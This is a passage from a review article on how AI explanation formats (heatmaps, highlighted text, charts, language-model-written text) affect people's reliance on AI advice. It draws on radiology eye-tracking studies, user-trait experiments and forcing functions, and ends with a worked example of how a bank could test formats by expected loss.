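| The AI's answer only | 71.7% |

The differences were not statistically significant, so they are not good evidence that highlights helped or hurt. Across the whole experiment, including the groups with written explanations, people accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones.

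Participants rated highlights chosen by people 1.2 points more helpful on a five-point scale than those chosen by integrated gradients, but the group with integrated gradients had the highest accuracy. Pafla and colleagues speculate that this group read the passages more carefully because the highlights seemed less helpful. The group did take longer than the one with human highlights, which fits this idea, but its lead in accuracy was too small to need an explanation.

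People who trusted the AI more tended to do worse (r = −0.38). This is partly a result of the study's design, because half of the AI's answers were wrong and distrust therefore helped. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, equally distrustful people might well have done worse than trusting ones.

Pafla and colleagues also propose that readers have an "explanation confirmation bias", meaning they approve of highlights that cover the words they would have chosen themselves. The researchers noticed this in their own reactions while preparing the experiment. It would fit Schuff and colleagues' finding that readers rate a word's importance partly by how much they think it should matter. If the bias is real, a heatmap will be most convincing when the AI makes the same mistake as the reader. The experiment didn't test this directly.

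### How a mark can change the search

These results may occur because a mark changes where people search. A box on an X-ray draws the doctor's eye to one area. If the AI is right, the doctor finds the problem there and quickly agrees. If it is wrong, the doctor may see something plausible in the box and stop looking before finding the real problem elsewhere. Two eye-tracking studies of radiologists support parts of this explanation.

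In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes and, at least two weeks later, without them. The gaze results come from 96 X-rays in which the box correctly marked a nodule or mass. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) studied 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms with and without an AI that marks suspicious areas and scores them from 1 to 100.

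| Change with AI marks | Chest X-rays | Mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the first look at the lesion | 1.3 s shorter | No clear change |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 1.3 s longer | 1.0 s longer |
| Share of the lungs or breast examined | 10.5 points higher | 1.6 points lower |
| Total reading time | 4.9 s longer | No clear change |

Both eye-tracking studies found that radiologists looked at lesions for longer when they had AI marks, but only the chest X-ray study found that they looked there sooner. The evidence that marks speed up agreement is weaker. In the experiment with boxes and example images, physicians were faster with boxes than with example images, which are also a form of explanation. Neither eye-tracking study found that radiologists read faster with marks than without AI.

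The studies found different effects of marks on how much of an image radiologists examined. With AI, radiologists examined less of the breast (9.5% compared with 11.1%) but more of the lungs. The chest X-ray result may partly reflect the order of the sessions, because everyone read with boxes first and may have been quicker and less thorough in the second session, without boxes, once they were used to the task.

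The narrower search in mammography may have come from the scores rather than the marks. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that low scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. Gommers and colleagues interpret the change as a more efficient search, and the radiologists did become better at distinguishing cancer from healthy tissue. But they also acknowledge, in a passage quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), that radiologists examined the images "less comprehensively" with AI. A less comprehensive search saves effort when the marks are right, but could be dangerous when the AI has missed a cancer.

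None of these studies directly observed the last step, in which a wrong mark keeps someone from finding the real problem. Matsumoto and colleagues reported accuracy for wrong boxes but didn't analyse gaze. On 12 healthy X-rays where the box marked something harmless, such as overlapping ribs, the three radiologists gave 23 correct readings out of 36 with the boxes and 31 out of 36 without them.

Another 12 X-rays are a closer test because each contained a lesion, but the only box marked a different spot. The published totals imply that the radiologists found the lesion in 15 of 36 readings with the misplaced boxes and 21 of 36 without them. One radiologist accounted for the whole decline, finding eight of the lesions without boxes and none with them. The other two did as well or slightly better with the boxes.

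Even for that radiologist, the misplaced box may not have stopped the search. On 12 other X-rays, where the AI missed the lesion and showed no box, the same radiologist found only two lesions, compared with eight in the session without AI. The radiologist may have treated any unmarked area as healthy, whether or not there was a box elsewhere. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare where people look after a wrong box with where they look when the AI marks nothing.

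### What a heatmap leaves out

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, cited by Pafla and colleagues, argues that highlighting the relevant parts of an input doesn't explain how the model used them. A heatmap over a hazy area of the lung could look the same whether the AI had detected the blurred edges of an infection or mistaken a skin fold for disease. The doctor has to work out how the AI interpreted the area, and will probably think first of an interpretation that fits the AI's suggestion.

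In one of Wazzan and colleagues' hotel examples, the heatmap highlights the decorative scarves across the beds in two photographs because they contributed most to the AI's similarity score. This could mislead users into thinking that the rooms belong to the same hotel, but the scarves have different stripes, and the lamps outside the highlighted area differ too. The heatmap accurately shows where the AI found a similarity, but not that the similarity is superficial.

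The marks can also leave out useful evidence when the AI is right. In another pair of photographs, the heatmap highlights the headboard and lamps. The rooms also have similar artwork, which the AI didn't rely on but a user could use to confirm the match.

Highlighted words have the same limitation. One of Pafla and colleagues' questions was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The passage gives the title, Khagan, and adds that he was also "posthumously declared the founder of the Yuan dynasty". The AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the highlights included the words "posthumously declared". The highlights show that the AI relied on a phrase that resembles the question, but not why it chose a description instead of the title. To a reader who checks only the highlighted phrase, it will seem to support the wrong answer.

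Some conclusions have no single location to mark. A healthy X-ray has no abnormality to point to, and fluid in the lungs often affects large areas on both sides. The experiment comparing boxes with example images included one case of each. When the advice was right, physicians decided faster with boxes in six of the eight cases. The exceptions were the healthy X-ray (17.3 seconds with boxes and 13.3 with example images) and the one with fluid in the lungs (25.5 and 22.4 seconds). Example images may be easier to use in such cases because they show what a condition looks like as a whole. Two cases can't establish this, though, and physicians were still slightly more accurate with boxes in both.

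## Combining pictures with text, and how users differ

A sentence can supply some of what a heatmap leaves out by naming what the AI took the coloured area to be. A doctor can then check that area for the feature described. A contradiction between the sentence and the heatmap may also help the doctor notice an error.

Such a warning is likely only if the text and the picture come from partly separate sources. A language model that writes its text from the heatmap will usually repeat the heatmap's mistakes. A contradiction also doesn't show the doctor which explanation is wrong, or whether the advice is wrong, so it could lead people to reject good advice.

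*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes four criteria for choosing a second explanation. The second explanation should offer something new, differ from the first in its level of detail, avoid repeating it, and share enough context with it for people to connect the two. A template sentence that only names the reddest region of a heatmap would do badly on these criteria because the heatmap already shows that region.

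Combining pictures with text may also do harm. The combination takes longer to read, and people who barely look at one explanation are unlikely to compare two. A picture and paragraph that agree may seem like more evidence than they are, as the two agreeing assessments did in the used-car experiment.

In the chest X-ray trial, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with text and a heatmap together than with text alone. Other tests of combinations have been less encouraging.

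### Adding words to charts

In *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022) had 375 people judge the credibility of statements taken from fact-checking websites. Each person used a slider from 1 to 100 to rate four statements, one from each quarter of the scale. A rating was correct if it fell in the statement's quarter.

A control group worked without AI. The other five groups received an AI's assessment explained in text, charts, speech, charts with text, or charts with speech. The text followed a template that gave the AI's verdict, the probability that the statement was true, the number of web articles for and against it, and the average credibility of the sources. The speech was a recording of a computer voice reading the same text. As Robbemond and colleagues describe them, the charts showed the same numbers but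 did not state the verdict in words.

| What people received | Correct ratings |
|---|---|
| No AI | 34.1% |
| Charts | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% |
| Charts and text | 49.6% |
| Speech | 55.6% |
| Charts and speech | 55.3% |

People did not reliably do better with charts alone than without AI, but they did with each of the other four versions. Adding text to the charts raised accuracy by 11 percentage points and adding speech raised it by almost 17, but adding charts to text or speech made hardly any difference. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the words rather than the combination. The advantage of text over charts is less certain, because a rough calculation from the published figures puts it just short of statistical significance.

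According to cognitive load theory, people can take in more when information reaches both the eyes and the ears, so charts with speech should work better than charts with text. The results were in that direction, but speech did just as well without the charts. This may be because people found speech harder to skip than written text.

The AI's assessment was always right, so anyone who copied its percentage onto the slider would have scored 100%. Accuracy in this experiment therefore measured only agreement with the AI. The results show that text reduced under-reliance, but not whether it would have increased over-reliance if the AI had sometimes been wrong. The control group had no AI advice at all, so its lower score doesn't show what the explanations added to the advice.

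Across all groups, accuracy rose from 35.5% on the first statement to 63.2% on the fourth, although participants received no feedback on their answers. They may have learned to read the display, but they also grew more willing to follow an AI without finding out whether it was right. Trust ratings did not differ reliably between groups.

### Why people like having both

*Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users* (Szymanski, Conati and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations in an app for people with chronic pain. The 262 participants each described a recent flare-up and their reaction to it. The app then used rules based on the knowledge of ergonomists and other specialists to make a recommendation, such as a mindfulness exercise.

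The visual explanation listed the themes in the person's answers and highlighted the ones the recommendation was based on. The textual explanation gave a reason for the recommendation, for example that negative emotions make pain feel worse and that mindfulness can reduce those emotions. The visual explanation gave no such reason, so the two differed in content as well as form.

Participants first used a version of the app with either a picture or text, then described another flare-up and saw both together. Of those who had started with the picture, 83.7% preferred the combination, as did 73.7% of those who had started with text. However, everyone saw the combination last, so some people may have preferred it because it was new or because they had got used to the app.

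Participants' comments partly explain the preference. They liked the picture because it gave them a quick overview, but found it lacking in detail, and some thought it only summarised what they had typed in. They found the text more specific but duller and harder to scan. This fits the picture-global prediction, although the comments are about how people read the explanation, not how they examined the case behind it. A minority found the combination overwhelming or saw no use for the visuals.

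Although people preferred the combination, it did not reliably change their ratings of trust, transparency, persuasiveness or satisfaction. Szymanski and colleagues report strong statistical evidence that people found the combination more useful. But in their breakdown by personality, average usefulness rose by 1.6 points out of 100 in one group and fell by 3.9 in the other, which is hard to reconcile with a clear gain. They did not test whether people understood the recommendations better or chose more suitable ones.

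### Language-model text beside a picture

Language models have made it easy to add a written explanation to any heatmap or chart. *Do Language Models Help or Harm?* (Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding such text, using an AI that identified dog breeds in photographs. Participants saw either a Grad-CAM heatmap alone or a heatmap with an explanation by GPT-4o. The text made them more confident, especially when the AI was right, but not more accurate overall. With the text, they were also more likely to accept the AI's wrong predictions.

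In the chest X-ray trial, by contrast, participants accepted about as many wrong suggestions with the combination as with a heatmap alone. Medical training may be part of the reason, since a person told that a dog has a curled tail can check for it without knowing which other breeds have one.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), 128 participants viewed seven visual explanations, including heatmaps and several kinds of chart, once with an accompanying text by GPT-5.6 Sol and once without. After each viewing, they rated on five-point scales how well they felt they understood the model and how much they trusted its prediction.

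With the text, average felt understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Felt understanding rose in all seven cases. An earlier run with 63 people and texts by GPT-4o had similar gains of 0.43 points in understanding and 0.30 in trust, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on having the latest model.

These ratings can't show whether people really understood more. Truss and colleagues suggest that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding. People spent only about 5% longer on a page when it had text, a difference that could be due to chance. The text may have saved them time puzzling over the picture, or many of them may have only skimmed it.

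The content of the texts may also have raised trust directly. With a heatmap of a circuit board with a suspected defect, participants read where to look, but also that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. That result could lead a reader to trust heatmaps without understanding the one on the screen. The circuit board was one of the two cases with the largest gains in both understanding and trust.

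In the statistical analysis, the rise in felt understanding accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust (0.24 of 0.26 points). But participants gave both ratings for the same page, so a good general impression of it could have raised both. They also saw each picture with and without text, so they could probably guess what the researchers were testing.

### Felt understanding and better decisions

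Measures of how well users feel they understand an AI and how well they do when tested can give opposite results. *On the Influence of Cognitive Styles on Users' Understanding of Explanations* (Riefle, Benz and colleagues, 2022) reports a small pre-test in which 30 people predicted whether customers would cancel their phone contracts. An AI's prediction came with example customers, a rule, or a chart of how much each feature mattered. Participants then answered questions about the AI, such as whether its prediction would change if a customer's monthly charge were different.

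| Explanation | Felt understanding (out of 5) | Correct answers (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Example customers | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Rule | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Feature chart | 3.9 | 2.0 |

People felt they understood the examples least, but they answered the most questions correctly when given examples. With only ten people per explanation, this is weak evidence.

*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports a similar mismatch in a larger experiment, in which 288 people accepted or rejected loan applications, most of them with an AI's help. Participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than feature-based ones. Yet of the four kinds of explanation, counterfactuals had the largest estimated benefit for accuracy, although it missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance (p = .015 against .01).

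Neither experiment compared pictures with text, but *Visual, Textual or Hybrid* (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, 2021) did, using an AI that predicted how long people would take to read a news article. According to Robbemond and colleagues, participants preferred the graphical explanations but identified the reading time more accurately with text. The later pain study, which shares two authors with the 2021 paper, describes the same result as lay users preferring formats they unknowingly did worse with.

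Users sometimes prefer the format that also works better for them. In the experiment with weather and sleep apps, people found text more satisfying and understood it better. But in the chest X-ray trial, people ranked text first even though it led them to accept the most errors. A designer can't tell from users' preferences alone which of these situations applies. Preferences can show which format people are willing to read, but they are weak evidence of which one will help them decide.

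### Experts and newcomers

The same 2021 experiment is often cited as evidence that experts and lay people need different explanations. According to Riefle and colleagues, it showed that experienced users coped well, while novices misunderstood the explanations and made wrong decisions because of them. A misread explanation may be worse than none, since users don't know they have misread it.

Text might help newcomers by telling them how to read a picture. In the study by Truss and colleagues, the added text increased perceived understanding and trust more for people who seldom used explanation tools than for people who used them often. Experience with AI in general had the opposite effect on trust, which the text increased more for frequent users. But 59% of the participants reported using explanation tools at least weekly, which seems high for an online sample, so some of them may have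 misunderstood the question.

A larger gain for newcomers isn't necessarily good for them. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people without AI experience followed advice with written explanations almost equally often whether it was right or wrong. Truss and colleagues didn't measure decisions, so their less experienced participants may have gained real insight or may just have been easier to impress.

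Experience with AI is also different from knowledge of the task. A radiologist who has never seen a heatmap can still recognise a healthy lung but may misread the colours, so text that explains them would help. A programmer who knows exactly how Grad-CAM works can't recognise a healthy lung, and no short explanation can provide the medical knowledge needed to do so.

### Rational and intuitive thinkers

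Cognitive style is a person's habitual way of processing information. People with a rational style gather information and compare options systematically, while people with an intuitive style rely more on first impressions and gut feeling. People with an intuitive style might also tend to process information globally, but this is only a guess.

Riefle and colleagues expected intuitive thinkers to understand examples better and rational thinkers to understand rules and feature charts better. Their pre-test was inconclusive because only seven of the 30 participants counted as intuitive, and both groups answered the most questions correctly with examples. Riefle, Hemmer and colleagues then ran the full experiment with 210 people (*The Role of Cognitive Styles for Explainable AI*, 2024) and concluded that designers should tailor explanations to people's cognitive styles.

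That experiment varied the type of explanation, so it doesn't show that rational thinkers need text or that intuitive thinkers need pictures. The bird experiment by Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues comes closer, because it compared written descriptions with example photographs. Cognitive styles affected people's decisions differently in the two formats. But the descriptions and photographs also contained different information, so the difference could be due to content rather than format.

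### Need for cognition

Researchers have more often studied need for cognition, which is how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. One might expect people who score high on it to read explanations more carefully and to benefit more from having two.

The pain study found the opposite for ratings. People with a high need for cognition rated the combination about 4 points out of 100 lower than the single format for trust, transparency and usefulness, while people with a low need rated it nearly 2 points higher. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that most participants already agreed with the recommendation, so those who enjoy thinking had little need for more explanation.

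These differences are small, and the statistical evidence for them is weak. The p-values ranged from .024 to .039, and none would remain significant under the correction for multiple tests that the researchers applied to their main comparisons. Both groups also preferred the combination to about the same degree.

In the loan experiment, Cau and Spano found no sign that need for cognition affected how accurate people were (p = .78) or how difficult they found the task (p = .47). They had expected people with a high need for cognition to do better with explanations. They point out that earlier studies with positive results mostly used simpler or more familiar tasks, such as choosing music or judging the nutrition in a meal. Several recent experiments, on art, job applications and exercise, also found no consistent differences.

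The same researchers then reported an exception in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025). They combined data from the loan experiment and a hiring experiment, and looked at cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence. The table shows how often people copied the AI's wrong answer.

| Need for cognition | Whole-model explanation | Single-case explanation |
|---|---|---|
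| Low | 28% | 11% |
| High | 17% | 24% |

Single-case explanations seemed to protect people who don't enjoy effortful thinking but mislead those who do. If this effect were stable, giving everyone the same explanation would harm one group or the other.

There are several reasons to doubt this result. The analysis rests on only 133 decisions, and the result was just significant (p = .041). It also reuses the loan data, so it isn't an independent test of the earlier finding. The published coefficients imply much higher rates of copying for the hiring task, about 81% and 62% for people with a low need for cognition, so the percentages in the table can't apply equally to both tasks. The comparison was also not between pictures and text, and in the loan experiment the "whole-model" explanation looks more like a single-case explanation because it was a rule for the application on the screen.

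### Openness and experience

In *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity*, Farmer and Ho (2025) used a game in which people guess geographical locations to study when people and an AI together do better than either does alone. This depended on how the explanation's format combined with the user's characteristics, including experience and openness, a personality trait that involves curiosity and a liking for new ideas.

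Openness also mattered in an experiment with 149 people who used an AI that flagged inappropriate comments. Of the many characteristics the researchers measured, only openness and age made a difference. This modestly supports studying openness further, but it doesn't replicate Farmer and Ho's result, because the task was different and the researchers weren't studying which format suits which users.

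### How far these differences have been replicated

No study appears to have replicated any of these links between a personal characteristic and a format using the same trait, the same formats and a similar task. *Explain it Like I'm Me* (Khadar, Timma and colleagues, 2025) describes the findings on personalised explanations as mixed. Researchers have tested need for cognition the most, and its effects have changed direction or disappeared from one study to the next.

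Most of the experiments are also too small to show whether the better format depends on the user. Suppose 200 people each see either a picture or text, and half of each group have a high need for cognition. Comparing the formats means comparing two groups of 100. Testing whether the difference between formats depends on need for cognition means comparing four groups of 50, which doubles the margin of error. Researchers would need four times as many people to detect an interaction as large as the difference between the formats, and sixteen times as many to detect one half that size.

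Researchers often make this worse by splitting participants at the median score, as Cau and Spano did at 3.5 on a five-point scale. People with nearly identical scores can then end up in opposite groups. The median also depends on who takes part, so the same person could count as "high" in one study and "low" in another. Using the full range of scores avoids both problems. Cau and Spano repeated their loan analysis that way and still found no effect.

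## Choosing and testing an explanation format

Designers will probably learn more from the AI's mistakes than from its users' personalities, because the mistakes show what an explanation has to help people notice, and no study appears to have replicated a link between a personal trait and an explanation format. A bank whose AI advises loan officers could choose a format as follows, although nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure.

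### Start with the AI's mistakes

The bank first needs to find out what its officers want to know. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2022) describe a collection of more than 50 questions that people ask about AI systems, based on interviews with 20 designers. They recommend choosing an explanation technique by the question it answers. A feature attribution explains why the AI advised against a loan, and a counterfactual shows what would have to be different for the AI to recommend it. An officer deciding on the loan may also want to know whether the AI is right. Neither technique answers that question unless the officer can compare the explanation with the applicant's file.

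The bank could then take 100 recommendations that turned out to be wrong and ask experienced officers what would have revealed each error.

| What would reveal the error | Example | Format to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The overall pattern | The AI reports steadily rising spending, but one large purchase caused the whole rise | A line chart of monthly spending |
| One detail | The AI counted a transfer between the applicant's own accounts as income | The list of deposits, with those counted as income marked |
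| A step in the calculation | The AI left an existing loan out of the applicant's debts | A sentence for each step, linked to the figures behind it |
| Nothing in the file | The applicant is about to lose their job | No explanation of the case |

The last column is only a starting point. Cognitive fit theory favours charts for trends and exact figures for details, but in experiments the format that seemed to suit the task hasn't always done better. The bank should also weigh errors by their cost, since five errors of €20,000 each matter more than fifty of €100 each.

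The bank also needs to check that the explanation is faithful, because most techniques that explain a complex model after the fact are approximations, as Liao and Varshney point out. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* separates faithfulness from plausibility (whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable) and utility (whether it helps people do what they are trying to do). An explanation can have one of these qualities and lack another, so officers' approval of a clear paragraph doesn't show that it is faithful or useful.

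### Link each claim to its evidence

An officer who reads that withdrawals exceeded deposits in June should be able to open the June figures from that sentence. The officer can then check the claim without searching for the evidence.

Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested such links in a chatbot that analyses visits to an online shop. If the chatbot reports that 31.3% of users abandoned their purchases, pointing at the number opens a panel showing how it was calculated. In this example, the chatbot kept only mobile visits from South Africa, calculated that 67.3% of these visitors put something in the cart and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first. The panel also shows that the 31.3% is a share of all these visitors, not only of those who had put something in the cart.

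Two experiments, each with 90 people, compared these citations with the program code behind the claims and with no explanation. Participants rated the accuracy of ten claims from −3 to +3. All the claims were correct in the first experiment, and four were wrong in the second.

| Average accuracy rating | No explanation | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, correct claims | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
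| Second experiment, correct claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Second experiment, wrong claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

Citations and code both made correct claims seem more accurate, with no reliable difference between them. Citations did much better than code on wrong claims, which people with no explanation rated as fairly accurate. Code was at a disadvantage because four blocks of it covered all ten claims, so people had to work out which lines belonged to which claim. About half of the people who saw code also had little or no programming experience.

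However, the citations also marked wrong claims in red, along with the part of the analysis that contradicted them, so people could reject these claims because of the colour without following the analysis. As with the maze path that turned blue after crossing a wall, a system that could reliably mark its errors could correct them instead. A fairer test would show the same panel without the red marks. Law and colleagues also measured how accurate the claims seemed, not what people decided. They displayed each panel automatically, but many people might never open it in ordinary use.

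### When to show no explanation

When an AI error leaves no evidence that a user could find, an explanation can't reveal the error, but it can still make the advice more persuasive. The same applies when officers could find the relevant evidence but wouldn't know how to judge it, as with the ambiguous biographies in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

In these cases, the bank could show the recommendation with a confidence figure, provided that the figure is lower when the AI is more likely to be wrong. It could also send uncertain cases to a second officer, or withhold the recommendation where officers do better alone. The bank could also vary the format by case, showing a chart when the AI's reason is a trend and no explanation when the reason is a combination of thirty weak signals.

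### Making people think before they accept

An explanation can help only users who look at it. A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts quick acceptance of an AI's advice and prompts users to think about the case themselves. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of these functions with pictures of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then choose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right about the first choice 75% of the time.

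Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence figure. The explanation listed each replacement's similarity in flavour and reduction in carbohydrates. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table combines these three forcing functions because the analysis of 199 people found no reliable differences among them.

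| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (out of 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Forcing functions clearly reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that people with forcing functions picked the right ingredient in about 67% of the cases where the advice was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the explanation immediately. This rough calculation from adjusted averages suggests that forcing people to think also made them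 reject some good advice.

People found the system more complex with a forcing function, but they didn't find the task more difficult. The small drops in trust and preference could be due to chance. Still, when the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its design by satisfaction ratings might remove the feature that helps people catch the AI's errors.

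Later results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before judging a draft, some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and others had no questions. People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, but they did reliably better only than those who answered the what-if questions, not those who had no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, people who looked for assumptions gave less accurate feedback than those who had no questions. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, and mental load didn't differ between the groups.

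*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing functions made people more inclined to defer to a machine, and mentions that doctors can become tired of alerts. An officer who must answer the same question before each of forty decisions may soon answer it without thinking.

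Withholding part of an explanation is another way to make people think, but in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations reduced over-reliance less than full ones, both when people corrected grammar and when they looked for the shortest route through a network. Hiding part of an explanation seems to be a mistake when the full version makes the answer easy to check.

A simple warning that the AI can make mistakes may also help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found in three experiments with medical decisions that such warnings made people less likely to adopt the AI's biases.

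### Six kinds of support for choosing meals

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared explanations with other ways of engaging people. They asked 108 people which of two photographed meals was better for someone with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 pairs, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's recommendation, and then received one of six kinds of support, with 18 people per kind:

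- a written reason
- outlines and labels on the foods in the photographs
- the AI's confidence and an estimate of the participant's own chance of being right
- a request to rate their own confidence and the AI's
- three questions about the meals
- a bar chart of how often the AI and the participant had been right so far

Before they received any support, people were about as likely to switch to the AI's choice when it was wrong as when it was right. They switched in 94 of 203 cases (46%) when they had first picked the better meal and the AI recommended the other, and in 200 of 481 cases (42%) when they had first picked the worse meal and the AI recommended the better one.

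The paper is most consistent about the confidence figures. It reports that they improved accuracy (p = .004) and helped people follow the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong. This fits Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, in which probabilities produced the best results. Asking people to enter their own confidence ratings did not reliably improve accuracy, and those participants rated the system's ease and usefulness at 4.1 out of 7, compared with 5.4 in the highest-rated group.

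The other results are hard to use because the paper contradicts itself. One passage attributes a gain in accuracy to the labelled photographs, but the discussion attributes it to the written reasons, so the paper doesn't establish whether text or pictures worked better. It also gives conflicting accounts of whether the questions helped people judge when to follow the AI.

The groups also differed before the support appeared, although the procedure was meant to be identical up to that point. After seeing only the AI's recommendation, people who would later see the bar chart changed 46% of their answers, compared with 7% to 18% in the other groups. The reported changes in satisfaction and trust are no more reliable, because participants first rated AI tools they already used and later rated the AI in the experiment.

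One participant noticed that the AI had identified pizza on a plate that had none, and felt inclined to pick the other meal. Naming things that users can see for themselves helps them catch such errors. But an AI can misidentify one food and still recommend the better meal, so catching an error can also lead people to reject good advice.

### A test of two formats

A bank that wanted to compare a written explanation with marked figures would need to give both groups the same information. If the text includes the fact that June withdrawals exceeded deposits by €110, the marked figures must show that too, and neither version should give a reason that the other lacks. A language model can phrase the sentences, but someone has to check that it hasn't added anything.

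Officers would be randomly assigned to one of four groups: a recommendation explained in text, a recommendation explained with marked figures, a recommendation alone, or no AI. The recommendation-only group would show whether either format is better than no explanation, and the no-AI group would show how often officers make the same mistakes without AI.

The cases should combine right and wrong advice with right and wrong explanations, as in Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues' bird experiment. A right explanation is best defined as one whose statements are true of the case, whichever answer it supports. For example, the AI might correctly state that spending rose in June but wrongly conclude that the applicant can't afford the loan. The wrong advice should include some errors that show in the overall pattern and some that show in a detail. Researchers should also record how difficult each case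 is for people working alone. According to Raees and Papangelis, studies of reliance often fail to consider this.

In the test, officers should make real decisions about loans. Some experiments instead ask people to predict the AI's output, but Buçinca and colleagues argue that such tasks make people pay extra attention to the explanation, so the results look better than they would in practice.

To measure processing, the computer could record which figures officers open. After some decisions, it could also hide the file and ask about the overall pattern and a detail. Officers who expect these questions may study the file more carefully, so the questions would themselves act as a forcing function. Leaving the questions out for half of each group would show whether they had changed officers' decisions.

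The test also needs enough wrong advice. Suppose officers follow 50% of wrong recommendations with one format and 40% with the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the bank would need about 385 independent decisions on wrong advice for each format. But decisions by the same officer aren't independent, because some people generally follow advice more than others. The number required is roughly

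385 × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here, k is the number of wrong recommendations each officer sees and ρ is the correlation between one officer's decisions. If ρ is 0.2, the bank needs about 180 officers per format when each sees three wrong recommendations, 108 when each sees ten, and 93 when each sees twenty. The diabetes experiment had 18 people per kind of support, and each saw an average of 4.5 wrong recommendations. A large group isn't enough if everyone sees the same three errors, because the result might apply only to those errors.

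Raising the share of wrong advice produces more errors to study without adding cases, but people may become suspicious of an AI that is wrong half the time. Keeping the AI's usual error rate and using more cases is safer. With an error rate of 20%, each officer would have to judge 50 cases to see ten errors.

### Comparing formats by expected loss

The test gives two numbers for each format, how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. To choose between formats, the bank also needs to know how often the AI is wrong and what each kind of mistake costs:

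expected loss per recommendation = e × o × W + (1 − e) × u × R

The AI's error rate is e. People follow a share o of its wrong advice, with a loss of W each time, and reject a share u of its right advice, with a loss of R each time.

Take only the cases in which the AI recommends granting a loan. Suppose a bad loan costs the bank €1,000 and turning away a good customer costs €200 in lost profit. The invented results of the test are:

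| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 60% | 10% |
| Marked figures | 30% | 25% |
| Recommendation alone | 45% | 14% |

If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, the expected loss per recommendation with text is 0.10 × 0.60 × €1,000 + 0.90 × 0.10 × €200 = €78. The next table gives the expected loss at three error rates.

| AI's error rate | Text | Marked figures | Recommendation alone |
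|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | **€31.60** | €55.00 | €36.44 |
| 10% | €78.00 | €75.00 | **€70.20** |
| 20% | €136.00 | **€100.00** | €112.40 |

Text is best when the AI's error rate is below about 5%, because officers then lose little by following the AI. Marked figures are best above about 13%, and showing no explanation is best in between. If the bank had compared only the two formats, it would have switched from text to marked figures at an error rate of 9.1% and missed that no explanation was better than either.

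The choice of format depends as much on the costs of mistakes as on the error rate. If a bad loan cost only €200, the same as a lost customer, text would be better than marked figures as long as fewer than a third of the recommendations were wrong.

Uncertain test results make the choice of format uncertain too. If officers might follow anywhere from 20% to 40% of wrong advice with marked figures, marked figures could become better than text at an AI error rate anywhere from 7% to 13%. A bank whose AI is wrong 10% of the time would need a larger test to choose between the two formats. The calculation also assumes that officers behave the same way at every error rate, but they may become more careful after seeing several bad loans. The bank should therefore repeat the test after a major update to the AI.

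The format that works best at the average error rate can also be the worse choice for some groups. Suppose the AI is wrong for 5% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, and 80% of applicants are salaried. The overall error rate is 8%, at which the loss per recommendation is €66.40 with text and €70 with marked figures. Using text for salaried applicants and marked figures for self-employed ones would reduce the loss to €59.20, if officers respond to each format in the same way for both groups.
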